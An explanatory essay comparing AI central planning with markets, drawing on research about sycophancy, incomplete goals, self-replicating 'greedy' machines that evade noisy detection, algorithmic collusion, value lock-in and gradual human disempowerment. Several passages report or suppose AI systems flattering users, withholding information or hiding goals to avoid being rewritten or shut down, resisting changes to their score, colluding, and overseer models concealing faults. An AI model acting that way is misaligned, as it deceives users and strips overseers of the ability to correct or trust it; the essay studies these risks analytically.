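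It is less clear that training on approval makes models sycophantic. Developers usually train a model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and finally on people's preferences between answers. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models after each stage. On three measures of sycophancy, the models had reached at least 92 per cent of their later scores before preference training began. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In the model SmolLM3, for instance, flattery in personal advice rose from 41 to 77 per cent after training on example answers, then fell to 74 per cent after preference training.

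People's preferences are not uniformly bad. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets of people's choices between answers. The chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones, but the differences were often largest where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

These results mean that ignoring approval ratings would not be enough to keep a planner from flattering people, since a system can learn flattery from its training text and examples. Citizens judging the planner's advice might also prefer a version that told them they were right.

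### Paying sellers for results

Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute want to keep markets but change what sellers are paid for. According to Cosmos Institute's summary of their argument, buyers usually pay for proxies such as hours, subscriptions or attention, because measuring the actual benefit to millions of customers would cost too much. Large sellers also know more than their customers and can offer them take-it-or-leave-it contracts. Klingefjord and Edelman propose AI intermediaries that people join voluntarily. An intermediary would pool its members' money, negotiate with sellers for them, find out how much each product had benefited them, and pay the sellers accordingly.

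Suppose 1,000 people want to learn Spanish and pay 28,000 in total through an intermediary. Half use an app that keeps them playing for an hour a day, and the other half use a duller app for 20 minutes a day. After six months, 100 people in the first group and 250 in the second can hold a conversation.

| | Payment by minutes of use | Payment by results |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbing app | 21,000 | 8,000 |
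| Duller app | 7,000 | 20,000 |

Payment by results rewards the app that teaches better. Some health insurance schemes already work this way, paying hospitals for keeping people healthy instead of for each treatment. The weakness is that a hospital can also profit by attracting patients who were already healthy. The Spanish apps could likewise look for customers who already spoke Portuguese, unless the intermediary measured what each person had learned.

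The Cosmos Institute objects that somebody has to define the benefit. A market price comes from people who risk their own money, but the intermediary's payments would depend on its own working definition of what is good for people. Even if members set the broad aims, the system would have to turn them into criteria, which most people would never inspect. Competition between intermediaries would help only if people could judge competing theories of what is good for them, and the institute doubts that this is easier than choosing between products.

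The objection is strong for goods such as friendship or a meaningful life, but weak for learning Spanish, because members can tell whether they can order lunch in it. The objection also applies to the existing market. Twitter ranked posts by a definition of what was worth seeing that few users had examined and that served them badly in politics. An intermediary would at least have to claim to serve its members, who could leave if they disagreed. A planner that paid for benefit across the whole economy would need the same kind of definition, but people could not leave if they disagreed with it.

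### Paternalism and manipulation

Critics of planning often accuse it of *paternalism*, or overriding people's choices for their own good. The danger depends on which preferences the planner serves. Suppose the planner takes away Ben's videos and gives him a piano, and he complains. If the planner serves his revealed or stated preferences, his complaint is evidence that it was wrong. If it serves his ideal preferences, it can treat the complaint as a sign that he hasn't thought hard enough, so nothing he says can prove it wrong.

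Informed preferences allow a fairer test, since the planner can tell Ben about his sleep and see whether he changes his mind. Holding people to limits they asked for is also hardly paternalistic. Many TikTok users in the experiment would have paid for a shutdown that included themselves. But a shutdown would also take the app away from users who wanted to keep it, and the planner would have to weigh the two groups' welfare against each other to decide whether that was justified.

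Sellers face the opposite accusation, that they manipulate people into wanting what is profitable. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can raise demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. In the TikTok example, if being left out worsened from −79 to −89, the average user would have to be paid $65 instead of $55 to leave. The app would look more valuable, although nobody would have gained anything. They mention that iPhones display messages from Android phones in green bubbles, which makes it obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

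Both charges get harder to assess when the system changes the preferences it is supposed to serve. Suppose a flat costs 50 to build and a house with a garden costs 80. People value the flat at 60 and the house at 100, so the house yields a net benefit of 20 and the flat 10. An advertising campaign then persuades them that the flat is worth 90, which raises its net benefit to 40, and builders switch to flats. People are now better off by 20 than they were with houses if we measure by their new preferences, but worse off by 10 if we measure by their old ones.

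A planner that maximised satisfied preferences would have a reason to run this campaign even if nobody had told it to. A company that built flats would have a reason too, but in a market another company could advertise gardens. That protection works only when some seller profits from resisting the change. Every video app gains if people get used to scrolling, and most companies that sell AI advice may gain if customers like being agreed with. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier research in which talking to agreeable models left people with more extreme and more certain attitudes.

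Forbidding all such influence would be impossible, because schools, friends and new products also change what people want. One test is whether people would have agreed to the change if they had known how it would happen. Ben might welcome lessons that made him care about music, but he would probably refuse a feed designed to make evenings without it feel dull. But the test gives a lot of power to the person's earlier self. A girl who grew up believing that women should not study might refuse an education she would later be glad of.

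A planner could instead ignore any satisfaction it created by changing people's tastes. It would then still value the flats at 60 after the campaign, and would have no reason to run it. But people came to want the Walkman partly because it existed, so the same rule would have given a planner little reason to make one.

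## What happens when the optimiser's goal is wrong

So far the planner has tried to serve people but had trouble working out what they wanted. A planner might also very effectively pursue a goal that leaves out something people value.

### Whatever the goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model of this case. In the model, people care about several features of the world, which all draw on the same limited resources, and a machine maximises a score that covers only some of those features.

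One of their examples is a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the variety of posts and the well-being of the community, and want to maximise the sum of the four. Variety and well-being are hard to measure, so they tell the system to maximise revenue plus engagement. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four numbers can add up to no more than 100. Suppose none of the numbers can fall below 0, and the site starts out varied and friendly but makes little money.

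| | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Engagement quality | 1 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Variety | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Well-being | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| The system's score | 2 | 10 | 14.1 |
| What the designers care about | 16 | 20 | 14.1 |

The system's score rises throughout. The designers' own total rises at first, because the site was neglecting revenue, and then falls below its starting point.

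Variety and well-being end up at their minimum because the system can trade a little of either for more revenue as long as any is left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that this happens with any score that omits something, provided the system settles in one state. They don't find this surprising, and they point out that the final state may not be a bad one.

Their main theorem covers the bad cases. Suppose that the more people have of something, the less another unit is worth to them relative to the resources it uses, and that this value eventually falls towards zero. Then, roughly speaking, if one of the omitted features can get worse without limit, there is no limit to how badly off people end up. A city's water, for example, can go from pleasant to undrinkable to deadly, whereas variety on a website can only fall to nothing.

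The result can fail without this condition. If a unit of revenue always made up for a unit of well-being and used the same resources, the system could keep swapping one for the other indefinitely without doing harm. The model also assumes that everything people value uses up the shared resources. But a planner told only to maximise life expectancy would still supply clean water, because people need it to live long. An incomplete goal is most dangerous when the things it omits compete for resources with the things it measures.

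The proof also applies to a market with unpriced goods. A firm optimises for profit, which includes only things that have prices, so a firm that can profit by polluting the air or making streets noisy has a reason to keep doing so. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) make the same connection from economics, reading the first welfare theorem as a result about alignment that fails when something people value has no market.

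However, people in a market rarely push an unpriced good to its minimum. A landlord may keep an old tree he likes even though it lowers the rent he can charge. The theorem describes a system that pursues one score to the limit, but most owners have other goals, so they stop earlier.

### The vase and the unwritten contract

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think designers can't solve this problem simply by writing a better goal, because lawyers and economists have long known that people can't write complete contracts either. One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. Nobody thinks the buyer has to pay if the peas are rotten, even though the contract has no term about rotten peas. People don't foresee every case, and covering even the foreseeable ones would cost too much. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that mistakes in an AI's goal are "routine,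 predictable, and largely unavoidable".

Contracts between people work even though they are incomplete, because courts, customs and consciences supply the missing terms. Suppose someone pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, because if she broke it she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for the number of boxes it carries would knock the vase over.

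Telling the robot to disturb as little as possible would not fix this. The boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people need at once, and then nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those same people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems that can predict what a community would condemn and count that against an action, whatever the community's rules are.

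Economists also warn against rewarding whatever is easiest to measure. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying teachers a fixed salary can be better than paying them for test results, because a bonus would draw effort away from things the tests miss. Similarly, if a planner can easily count the patients a hospital treats but can't measure how well they are treated, it might do better to leave the count out of its score.

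In 2018 an AI that knew about vases was still a distant prospect. Language models now learn from vast amounts of human writing, and most could explain why the worker should walk around the vase. Getting a model to act on that knowledge is a separate problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days of releasing it, because the update flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

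A good human adviser does not need a written rule against praising bad ideas. OpenAI tested the update, but the tests did not stop its release. The episode is evidence that we cannot assume a planner is aligned just because capable people tried to align it. It does not show that the model had goals hostile to people, and OpenAI corrected the fault soon after users complained.

### Is the market already a misaligned superintelligence?

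Some writers think we already live with a powerful system that has the wrong goal. In 2017 the science fiction writer Ted Chiang discussed the fear that an AI told to pick strawberries might destroy civilisation to pick more of them. He argued that technology companies already pursued growth in this way, and that the people who feared such an AI were describing their own industry. Cosma Shalizi, who made the thousand-year estimate for Soviet planning, and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in 2023 that markets and bureaucracies resemble language models, in that all are vast, impersonal systems that process more information than any person could.

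A market combines knowledge that nobody holds in full, its firms pursue profit as a proxy for what people want, and nobody can switch it off. Its mistakes can also take a long time to correct. Doctors warned against leaded petrol in the 1920s, soon after companies began selling it, but the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021.

A market has no single goal. Negishi's weighted sum describes where an ideal market ends up, but nobody is trying to maximise it. If voters tax smoke, coal companies may fight the tax while filter makers lobby for it. An AI planner with one goal would have a reason to resist every change that would lower its score.

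Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, who also call corporations artificial agents, describe another difference between a corporation and an AI system. Google's photo software once labelled black people as gorillas. Nothing in the software's goal made this a serious error, but it was serious for Google because it offended customers, investors, advertisers and staff. A company that needs these people has to take some account of their values even if its owners care only about money.

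A company's dependence on people also limits how far it can pursue a wrong goal. It needs customers who can pay and workers who are fit to work, and it takes years to build factories and hire people, which usually gives governments time to respond. A superintelligent planner that used only machines might face none of these limits. The same would be true of a market in which AI had replaced the workers and did most of the buying, so the analogy could become more accurate as AI improves.

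### Machines that make machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models a market in which machines produce the goods. Each firm runs one machine on electricity, which is in fixed supply. The machine's software determines how much of its output becomes new machines with the same software and how much becomes goods for people. Each machine has to make one replacement to keep the number of machines constant. The best software makes exactly one and turns the rest of the output into goods for people.

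Now suppose an error creates a few greedy machines that make 1.01 copies each. If buyers can read the software, the price of greedy machines can fall to zero. It is then unprofitable to give them enough electricity to make more than one copy, so they never spread. Ely and Szentes proved that in this case a market can be efficient and stable. If buyers cannot tell the machines apart, greedy ones get as much electricity as the others and their number grows by 1 per cent each generation. Even greedier machines can later displace them in the same way. In the only stable outcome, machines make nothing but machines and people consume nothing, even though people still own all the firms and electricity.

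Real buyers would be somewhere in between, so Ely and Szentes also let them see a noisy measure of how many copies a machine has made. Suppose the measure can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and that errors become steadily rarer towards those limits. Ordinary machines then give readings between 0.9 and 1.1. A greedy machine gives itself away only with a reading above 1.1, which happens about 0.5 per cent of the time. Even if the owners scrap all its copies whenever this happens, it leaves on average

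1.01 × 0.995 ≈ 1.005

copies. Greedy machines would multiply about 140-fold in 1,000 generations. Better measurement does not solve the problem, because machines that are only slightly greedy are still almost impossible to detect. Ely and Szentes proved that with any noise at all, the only stable outcome is again the one in which people consume nothing.

The proof relies on the largest errors being very rare. If every error up to 0.1 were equally likely, a reading would expose the greedy machine 5 per cent of the time and it would leave only about 0.96 copies, so scrapping would work. Buyers in the model also judge each machine by a single reading, whereas a firm that tracked a family of machines could average many readings and notice the extra 0.01. Nobody in the model can rewrite or ban the software.

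The model is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows that owning the machines may not be enough to benefit from them. It is not a reason to prefer a planner, because a planner would have the same problem if it let machines copy themselves and judged them by noisy readings.

### Correcting a wrong goal

Since nobody will get a goal completely right the first time, a lot depends on how each system finds and corrects its mistakes. Suppose a bakery replaces its butter with a cheaper, worse-tasting substitute. Customers go elsewhere, the bakery loses money, and it has to change back or close. A rival that kept using butter can take its customers without anyone having to investigate which recipe was better.

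This works for faults that buyers notice and can avoid. It did little for the students who wanted everyone to leave TikTok, and it does nothing for people downwind of the bakery. It also works badly when all sellers make the same mistake. Before 2008, many banks relied on the same ratings of mortgage bonds, so when the ratings proved wrong, few sound rivals could take over.

People served by a planner could not switch to a competitor, so they would depend on somebody to oversee the planner, retrain it or shut it down. An off switch is not enough by itself, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show with a worst case. If a machine is free to do anything to raise its score, it could do enormous damage for a tiny gain as soon as it starts, and in that case the only safe choice is never to start it.

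Better results are possible if the machine wastes nothing, meaning that it reduces an omitted feature only to get more of a measured one. People can then write a score for whatever is most valuable to them at the moment, run the machine briefly, look at the result and write a new score. On the website, revenue plus engagement is the right score at the start, when both are at 1. The designers should replace it or stop the system when all four features reach 5.

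Another safeguard is to have the machine leave unchanged every feature that its goal omits. Any rise in its score is then a real improvement. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a machine avoid affecting things nobody has listed.

Repeated correction also works only under demanding conditions. People have to notice changes in well-being, which the designers left out of the machine's score because they could not measure it. The machine has to change the world slowly relative to how often people check on it, and it must not stop them from changing its score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss limiting how hard an AI optimises. A planner that had to wait for people to check its work would lose some of its speed advantage over a market.

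Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI that expects people to rewrite its goal could withhold information to prevent this. They also draw a less sinister problem from a 1997 paper by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. A subordinate who expects a well-informed boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so close oversight can leave both of them knowing less. Whether an AI planner would respond this way is speculative.

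Shutting down a planner would also be far more disruptive than withdrawing a product. OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update quickly because it could restore the previous version. If a planner scheduled a country's food deliveries, switching it off would stop the deliveries unless another system was ready to take over. People might put up with a faulty planner for a long time because they had no replacement.

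### Two advisers with opposite biases

Another approach is to let several misaligned systems compete. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) shows when this serves a user about as well as one perfectly aligned system would.

Suppose Ben is deciding how much fertiliser to use. The right amount, y, depends on his soil, which two AI advisers understand and he does not. If he uses the amount a, his loss is (a − y)². One adviser belongs to a fertiliser company and wants him to use b too much. The other belongs to a water company downstream and wants him to use b too little. Their losses are

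(a − y − b)² and (a − y + b)²,

and the average of the two is (a − y)² + b². Since b² is the same whatever Ben does, the average of the advisers' goals ranks his choices exactly as he does, even though neither adviser agrees with him.

The *convex hull* of the advisers' goals is the set of all weighted averages of those goals, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. Collina and colleagues require the user's goal to lie in or near this set, apart from a constant such as b². The biases can differ in size. If one adviser wants 1 too much and another wants 3 too little, their biases cancel when the first gets three quarters of the weight. But if both advisers worked for fertiliser companies, no weights would make their biases cancel.

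To see why competition helps, let b be 2, and suppose that Ben follows whichever adviser would give him the better advice. If the winning advice is wrong by x, the advisers' losses are (x − 2)² and (x + 2)², which add up to 2x² + 8. Unless x is 0, the sum is more than 8, so at least one adviser loses more than 4. That adviser could offer honest advice instead, win Ben over and lose exactly 4. The advisers therefore have no reason to change their advice only when it is honest. (If Ben knew that one adviser always added 2, he could simply subtract it. Competition matters more when he can't undo the bias himself, for instance because an adviser hides something.)

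More generally, if some weighted average of the advisers' goals matches the user's goal to within ε, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems that each favour a different company's drugs. If every drug has a sponsor, the biases can cancel. But suppose five systems each overrate their own company's drug by 10 points, and one treatment, such as exercise, has no sponsor. On average, the systems then overrate each drug by 2 points compared with exercise, so the doctor could choose a treatment up to 2 points worse than the best one.

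Collina and colleagues also tested whether such averages exist. They had a language model rate films under 100 different versions of its instructions and compared the results with people's average ratings. The best weighted average had an error about 71 per cent smaller than that of the best single version, but the simple average did worse than the best single version. They found a similar pattern with real people's answers to opinion polls and with ethical judgements, though in the ethical test the same language model, with its original instructions, stood in for the human. These tests show that different errors can cancel out, but they don't show that companies' commercial interests do.

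The guarantee also depends on how everyone behaves:

- the advisers fix their ways of answering in advance, and each cares about what the user does even if she follows somebody else's advice;
- the user can work out how well each adviser would serve her, and makes the best use of what she learns;
- the advisers reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

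Collina and colleagues admit that such equilibria can be very hard to compute, and that the user in their model has a single goal, while a real population has many. In simulations with up to six advisers, the user always did at least as well as guaranteed, and adding a second adviser often helped a lot. But the simulations were tiny, with at most five possible states of the world and nine possible choices.

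### When the advisers cooperate

In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by acting alone, but advisers might still gain by acting together. Suppose the fertiliser company cares three times as much as the water company, so that the losses are 3(x − 2)² and (x + 2)². If they compete, Ben still gets honest advice, and they lose 12 and 4. If they agree to recommend 1 too much, they lose 3 and 9, which is 4 less in total. The fertiliser company can then pay the water company 6, which changes their losses to 9 and 3. Both companies are then better off than under honest advice, but Ben gets a worse crop.

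AI systems may not need an explicit agreement to keep prices high. Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple pricing programs in a simulated market learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. Whenever one cut its price, the others punished it with cuts of their own and then gradually returned to the higher price. Stephanie Assad and colleagues later studied German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software. Where two stations competed, their profit margins rose only if both had adopted it.

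Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that pricing agents built on language models also quickly arrived at high prices in simulated markets, although nobody had told them to collude.

Sellers all gain from high prices, so they have an obvious reason to collude. Colluding would probably be harder for Ben's advisers, because they want opposite things and would need some way to compensate each other.

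Competing systems can also share a fault without communicating. Cheng and colleagues found flattery to be common across 11 models from several companies, so a customer who switched models to avoid it might well have found it again. Companies train their models on similar text with similar methods, so the models' errors are less likely to cancel out than those of advisers with different backgrounds.

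A planner would have the same problem if its designers relied on other AI systems to oversee it. Overseers built from the same model might miss the same faults or help to conceal them. Rival organisations could build overseers that are more independent, but these organisations would need their own money, data and computers, so the planner could not control all of society's resources.

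## Who holds power and whose money counts

Newspapers, courts and opposition parties, like overseers, need resources that the planner doesn't control. If one system allocated all the paper, buildings and salaries, they would all depend on it. In *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?* (2023), a column in Diplomatic Courier, the economist Daron Acemoglu argues that this concentration of power would be a major concern even if an AI could gather all the data and do all the calculations that markets do.

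Acemoglu's example is the famine that killed five million Ukrainians in the early 1930s. He writes that Stalin had enough information to allocate grain well but used it to take as much as possible from the region, so a better computer would only have helped him find more grain to take.

A supporter of AI planning can reply that Stalin's government was not centrally aligned. A planner that gave weight to Ukrainians' lives would have left them the grain. But somebody has to set the planner's goal and retrain the planner when that goal turns out to be wrong, and whoever can do that controls everything the planner controls. That position becomes more valuable to seize as the planner becomes more capable.

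Stalin also needed thousands of officials and soldiers to search farms and carry off the grain. People in such jobs sometimes refuse orders, warn the victims or tell the outside world. Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to bribe. The same loyalty in an AI planner would remove this check on whoever controlled it.

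### Values that nobody can change

An AI planner could pursue the same goal for centuries, because software doesn't age and its owners can compare each copy with the original. Dictators die, and their successors often have different goals. In 2022 Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to fix a society's goals permanently, which is known as *value lock-in*. Lock-in could do great harm even if the people responsible meant well. For example, a government that had fixed its values in 1800 might still be enforcing slavery.

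Goldstein and Salib reply that the argument assumes one institution with uncontested economic and military dominance, and that no such institution has ever existed. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights help prevent one from forming. Goldstein and Salib also see no reason why rival groups would want a permanent bargain enforced by AI when they can already make contracts and laws that last as long as they choose.

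This reply is reasonable for today's democracies but less reassuring about an AI planner, because a country that gave one system authority over all its resources would have created much of the dominant institution that Goldstein and Salib say is missing.

### What voters can correct

Democracy lets people remove bad rulers without bloodshed. As Goldstein and Salib point out, voters only have to notice that things are going badly and vote the government out, which they can do without knowing which policy is best. The losing side accepts the result because it expects another chance to win.

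Elections also affect who benefits from public spending. Suppose a leader has 1 million to spend in a country of 1,000 adults. She can give her supporters cash or build a water system worth 5,000 to each adult. If ten generals keep her in power, she can give each of them 100,000, so they prefer the cash. If she needs 501 voters, the cash comes to just under 2,000 each, so they prefer the water system. Goldstein and Salib take this argument from *selectorate theory*, which explains leaders' policies by how many supporters they need to stay in office.

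The people who control a planner could need very few others. If AI ran the police, the factories and the tax office, even elected controllers might have little reason to keep pleasing voters.

A democracy could try to avoid this by letting voters choose the planner's goal and dismiss its managers. But challengers would need offices, staff and publicity. Milton Friedman argued in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962) that dissidents are safer when they can ask many private owners for money than when the state employs everyone. A planner could reserve resources for challengers, but they would have to trust it to keep doing so when they looked likely to win.

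Giving AI systems votes would create another danger, no matter who owned the factories. They are cheap to copy, so whoever bought the most computing power could buy an election. Goldstein and Salib suggest limiting AI systems' combined share of the vote, or denying the vote to those that merely carry out an owner's wishes. They would put such rules in the constitution so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them.

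### Customers without money

Private ownership spreads power among many people, but only among those who own something. A market gives more weight to people with more wealth, as the welfare weights in Ana and Ben's economy showed. If a pharmacy has one dose of a medicine left, and Ana will pay 500 to clear up a rash while Ben can pay only 50 to save his life, Ana outbids him. Most people's spending money comes from wages, so how well a market serves them depends on the value of their work.

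Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose this influence without any AI system seizing power. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work.
2. AI becomes better and cheaper at one job after another. Firms that replace their staff gain an advantage, so their competitors do the same.
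3. Wages shrink as a share of income. Firms sell less to workers and more to AI-run businesses and the owners of capital.
4. AI systems make more of the news, art and conversation, and culture depends less on what people create and pass on to each other.
5. A state that taxes AI profits and employs AI officials and police needs its citizens less, so it can ignore them more easily.
6. Each loss makes the others worse. For example, companies can use their wealth to influence laws, and those laws can make them richer still, until people can no longer recover their influence.

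Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes feedback that makes the problem worse, but none that slows it down. People who expect to lose their jobs can organise, vote and refuse to use the technology, and they may do so long before the worst happens. He therefore expects conflict and sudden reversals instead of a smooth decline. This makes disempowerment less automatic, but it doesn't show that people would win the conflict, since strikes, for example, are a much weaker threat when machines can do the strikers' work.

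### Starting with 90 per cent of the wealth

Small differences in growth can have large effects over time. Suppose people own 90 per cent of all wealth and AI systems own the other 10 per cent, and that people's wealth grows at 5 per cent a year while the AI systems' wealth grows at 10 per cent.

| Year | People's wealth | AI systems' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
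| 25 | 305 | 108 | 74% |
| 50 | 1,032 | 1,174 | 47% |
| 100 | 11,835 | 137,806 | 8% |

After 50 years people are more than 11 times richer, but they own less than half of all wealth. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative disempowerment from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford what they need. Relative disempowerment can lead to absolute disempowerment if people and AI systems compete for something in fixed supply, such as land. If both spend the same fraction of their wealth on land, people's share of it also falls from 90 to 47 per cent, however rich they have become.

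The most important assumption is that AI systems can own wealth. At present they legally cannot, so the faster-growing 10 per cent would belong to the people who own the AI systems. The table would then show a few people's wealth outgrowing everyone else's.

AI systems could also gain wealth without legal ownership, by keeping part of the return on money they manage for people. If they keep a fraction a of the return and reinvest it while total wealth grows by a factor of M, people's share falls from 100 per cent to about

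M^(−a).

With a at 0.1 and M at 1,000, people keep about half. At 7 per cent growth, that would take about a century.

The example also assumes that nobody spends anything, nobody pays tax, and the gap in returns lasts for 50 years or more. If people spent enough to cut their growth to 2 per cent, their share after 50 years would be 17 per cent instead of 47. If the AI systems earned only 6 per cent, people would still have 85 per cent.

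### Shares, taxes and transfers

People could keep up with the AI systems by owning the same assets. If human and AI wealth both grew at 10 per cent, people would still hold 90 per cent of the total. But this would do little for someone who owns no shares and whose wages are disappearing, so it would work for most people only if somebody first gave them capital.

In the example, the government could keep people's share at 90 per cent by taking 45 per cent of the AI systems' returns in tax each year and giving the money to people, provided they saved it. Goldstein and Salib expect voters to demand redistribution once many of them are losing their incomes. People would then have money to spend, so they would remain the economy's main customers even if AI did most of the work.

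Kulveit and colleagues object that this makes everything depend on the state. They compare a government funded by AI profits to *rentier states*, such as some oil-rich monarchies, which raise so much from oil that they hardly need their citizens' taxes or consent. Goldstein and Salib reply that in the standard theory a rentier state gets its money mainly from abroad, and that the oil states own their oil. If many citizens owned AI systems, the government would still depend on those citizens for revenue. Norway also has large oil revenues and remains a democracy.

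This reply is strong if ownership is widespread. Goldstein and Salib think democracy would also cope if one private company owned all the AI, because voters could easily seize the company or regulate it heavily. That is much less convincing, because a company that ran most of the economy might be able to stop the government from acting against it. And if the government did take over the company and kept its AI systems, the state would own its own source of revenue, as the oil monarchies do.

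It is also unclear why the powerful would keep paying for a welfare state. Goldstein and Salib use a theory by Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, in which elites who fear a revolution promise to share their wealth. The poor don't believe the promise, because the elites could break it once the danger had passed, so the elites make it credible by giving the poor the vote. AI police could remove the danger of revolution, and with it the elites' reason to share. Goldstein and Salib answer that new technology might also give citizens more dangerous weapons, and that AI agents might make demands of their own. Neither would be a comfortable basis for a welfare state, and the AI agents might demand transfers for themselves.

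### Trading with AI systems that have rights

Some writers think people would be safer if AI systems could own property. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, humans and AI systems with different goals are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma. It has the same structure as the fish farmers' problem. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below illustrate this, with the humans' payoff first.

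| | AI systems keep the peace | AI systems attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Humans attack | 7, 0 | 2, 2 |

Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue for damages. Humans and AI systems could then make many small trades over a long period, and fighting would end them. If future trade is worth 3 to each side, peace gives each 8, while a surprise attack gives the attacker 7. But a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, which gives it 2 instead of 0. Trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, and Salib and Goldstein say that these rights are not a panacea.

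Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, adds that an AI system has a reason to hide its goals if it expects people to shut it down or modify it for revealing them. With legal rights, it could negotiate openly. His argument is based on the benefit to humans and does not require that AI systems can suffer.

*The case for AI property rights* argues that AI systems with property would also want to preserve the legal system, because every owner would fear being next if seizing property became normal. That fear would protect people only if AI systems saw an attack on human property as a threat to their own. European settlers in North America generally respected each other's land titles while taking land from indigenous peoples.

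People would also need something to sell, and they might have it even if AI systems were better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 100 reports or make 20 chairs, while a person can write one report or make one chair. The AI system could write five reports in the time it takes to make a chair, so it gains by buying chairs from the person for fewer than five reports each. The person could earn almost five reports an hour by selling chairs, instead of writing one. This is the principle of *comparative advantage*, and it means that better AI can sometimes raise human wages.

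People need land, food and energy, which AI systems may be able to use too. If the resources that support a person for an hour could instead run an AI system that writes ten reports, a person who earns the value of five reports in that hour cannot afford them. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that human wages can fall as AI improves if people and AI systems compete for such resources. Trade would then give AI systems little reason to keep people alive, unless people owned the land or the power stations.

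Property rights would also let the growth in the wealth-share example begin. A government could grant the rights and tax the proceeds, but it would have to keep serving people while AI systems grew richer and had more to gain from influencing it.

In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, Barnett (2025) questions whether preventing human disempowerment should be the main goal. If AI systems' interests matter morally, some of what people lose goes to AIs whose interests also count. This transfer is still a loss if the aim is to serve human preferences.

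### Would competition preserve what people value?

Alexander feared that competition would eventually destroy everything the competitors valued. A more hopeful view draws on how human values evolved. Groups whose members trusted and helped each other could defeat groups whose members didn't, so competition helped produce affection, fairness and rules against cheating. AI systems that deal with each other for a long time might develop similar habits. Fierce competition also doesn't always produce uniformity. Many species of plankton live side by side in the sea, partly because the more common a species becomes, the more others can gain by exploiting its weaknesses.

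This makes cooperation among AI systems quite plausible, but it may not include people. Humans cooperate mostly with those who can help or harm them, and have treated most other animals much worse. Companies could keep their contracts with each other even in a world without people, so cooperation among them doesn't guarantee that people benefit.

People are also kind without calculating whether they will benefit, and a friend usually stays loyal when loyalty becomes inconvenient. An AI system that could calculate exactly when cooperation was worthwhile might not need feelings like kindness and loyalty, and would stop helping people when they had nothing left to offer.

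### Would a market stay a market?

So far the market has had many independent owners. Dai (2019), in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can, could change this. Large firms can spread their fixed costs over more output, but their employees have conflicting interests, so managers have to check on staff and departments hide information from each other. These problems grow faster than the firm. A firm whose workers were copies of one AI, all loyal to the same person, would avoid most of these problems.

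Suppose each worker produces 10, the firm has fixed costs of 900, and coordination costs each worker 0.01 for every worker in the firm. With n workers, the profit per worker is

10 − 900/n − 0.01n.

Profit per worker is highest at 300 workers, where it is 4. With 3,000 workers, the firm would lose about 20 per worker. If AI cut coordination costs by 99 per cent, the best size would rise to 3,000 workers and the profit to 9.4 per worker. If AI removed these costs completely, the firm would always gain by growing.

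Mergers between monopolies can benefit customers. Suppose one company sells all the flour and another sells all the bread, people buy 12 − p loaves at a price of p, and production costs nothing. The flour company charges 6 for each loaf's flour, so the bakery charges 9 a loaf and sells 3. If the companies merge, the flour costs the bakery nothing, so its most profitable price falls to 6 and it sells 6 loaves. Their combined profit rises from 27 to 36. Dai sees no reason, based on efficiency alone, why copies of one AI shouldn't end up running everything. A market could then become centrally controlled without anyone choosing a planner.

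Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, found much of the argument compelling but raised several objections in the comments. He argued that laws already prevent companies from gaining too much power, and he expected that to continue. Dai answered that merger laws mainly protect competition, and a merger between monopolies in different industries may not reduce it. Shah thought courts would follow the spirit of the law. He was more worried about governments, especially if citizens lost control of them.

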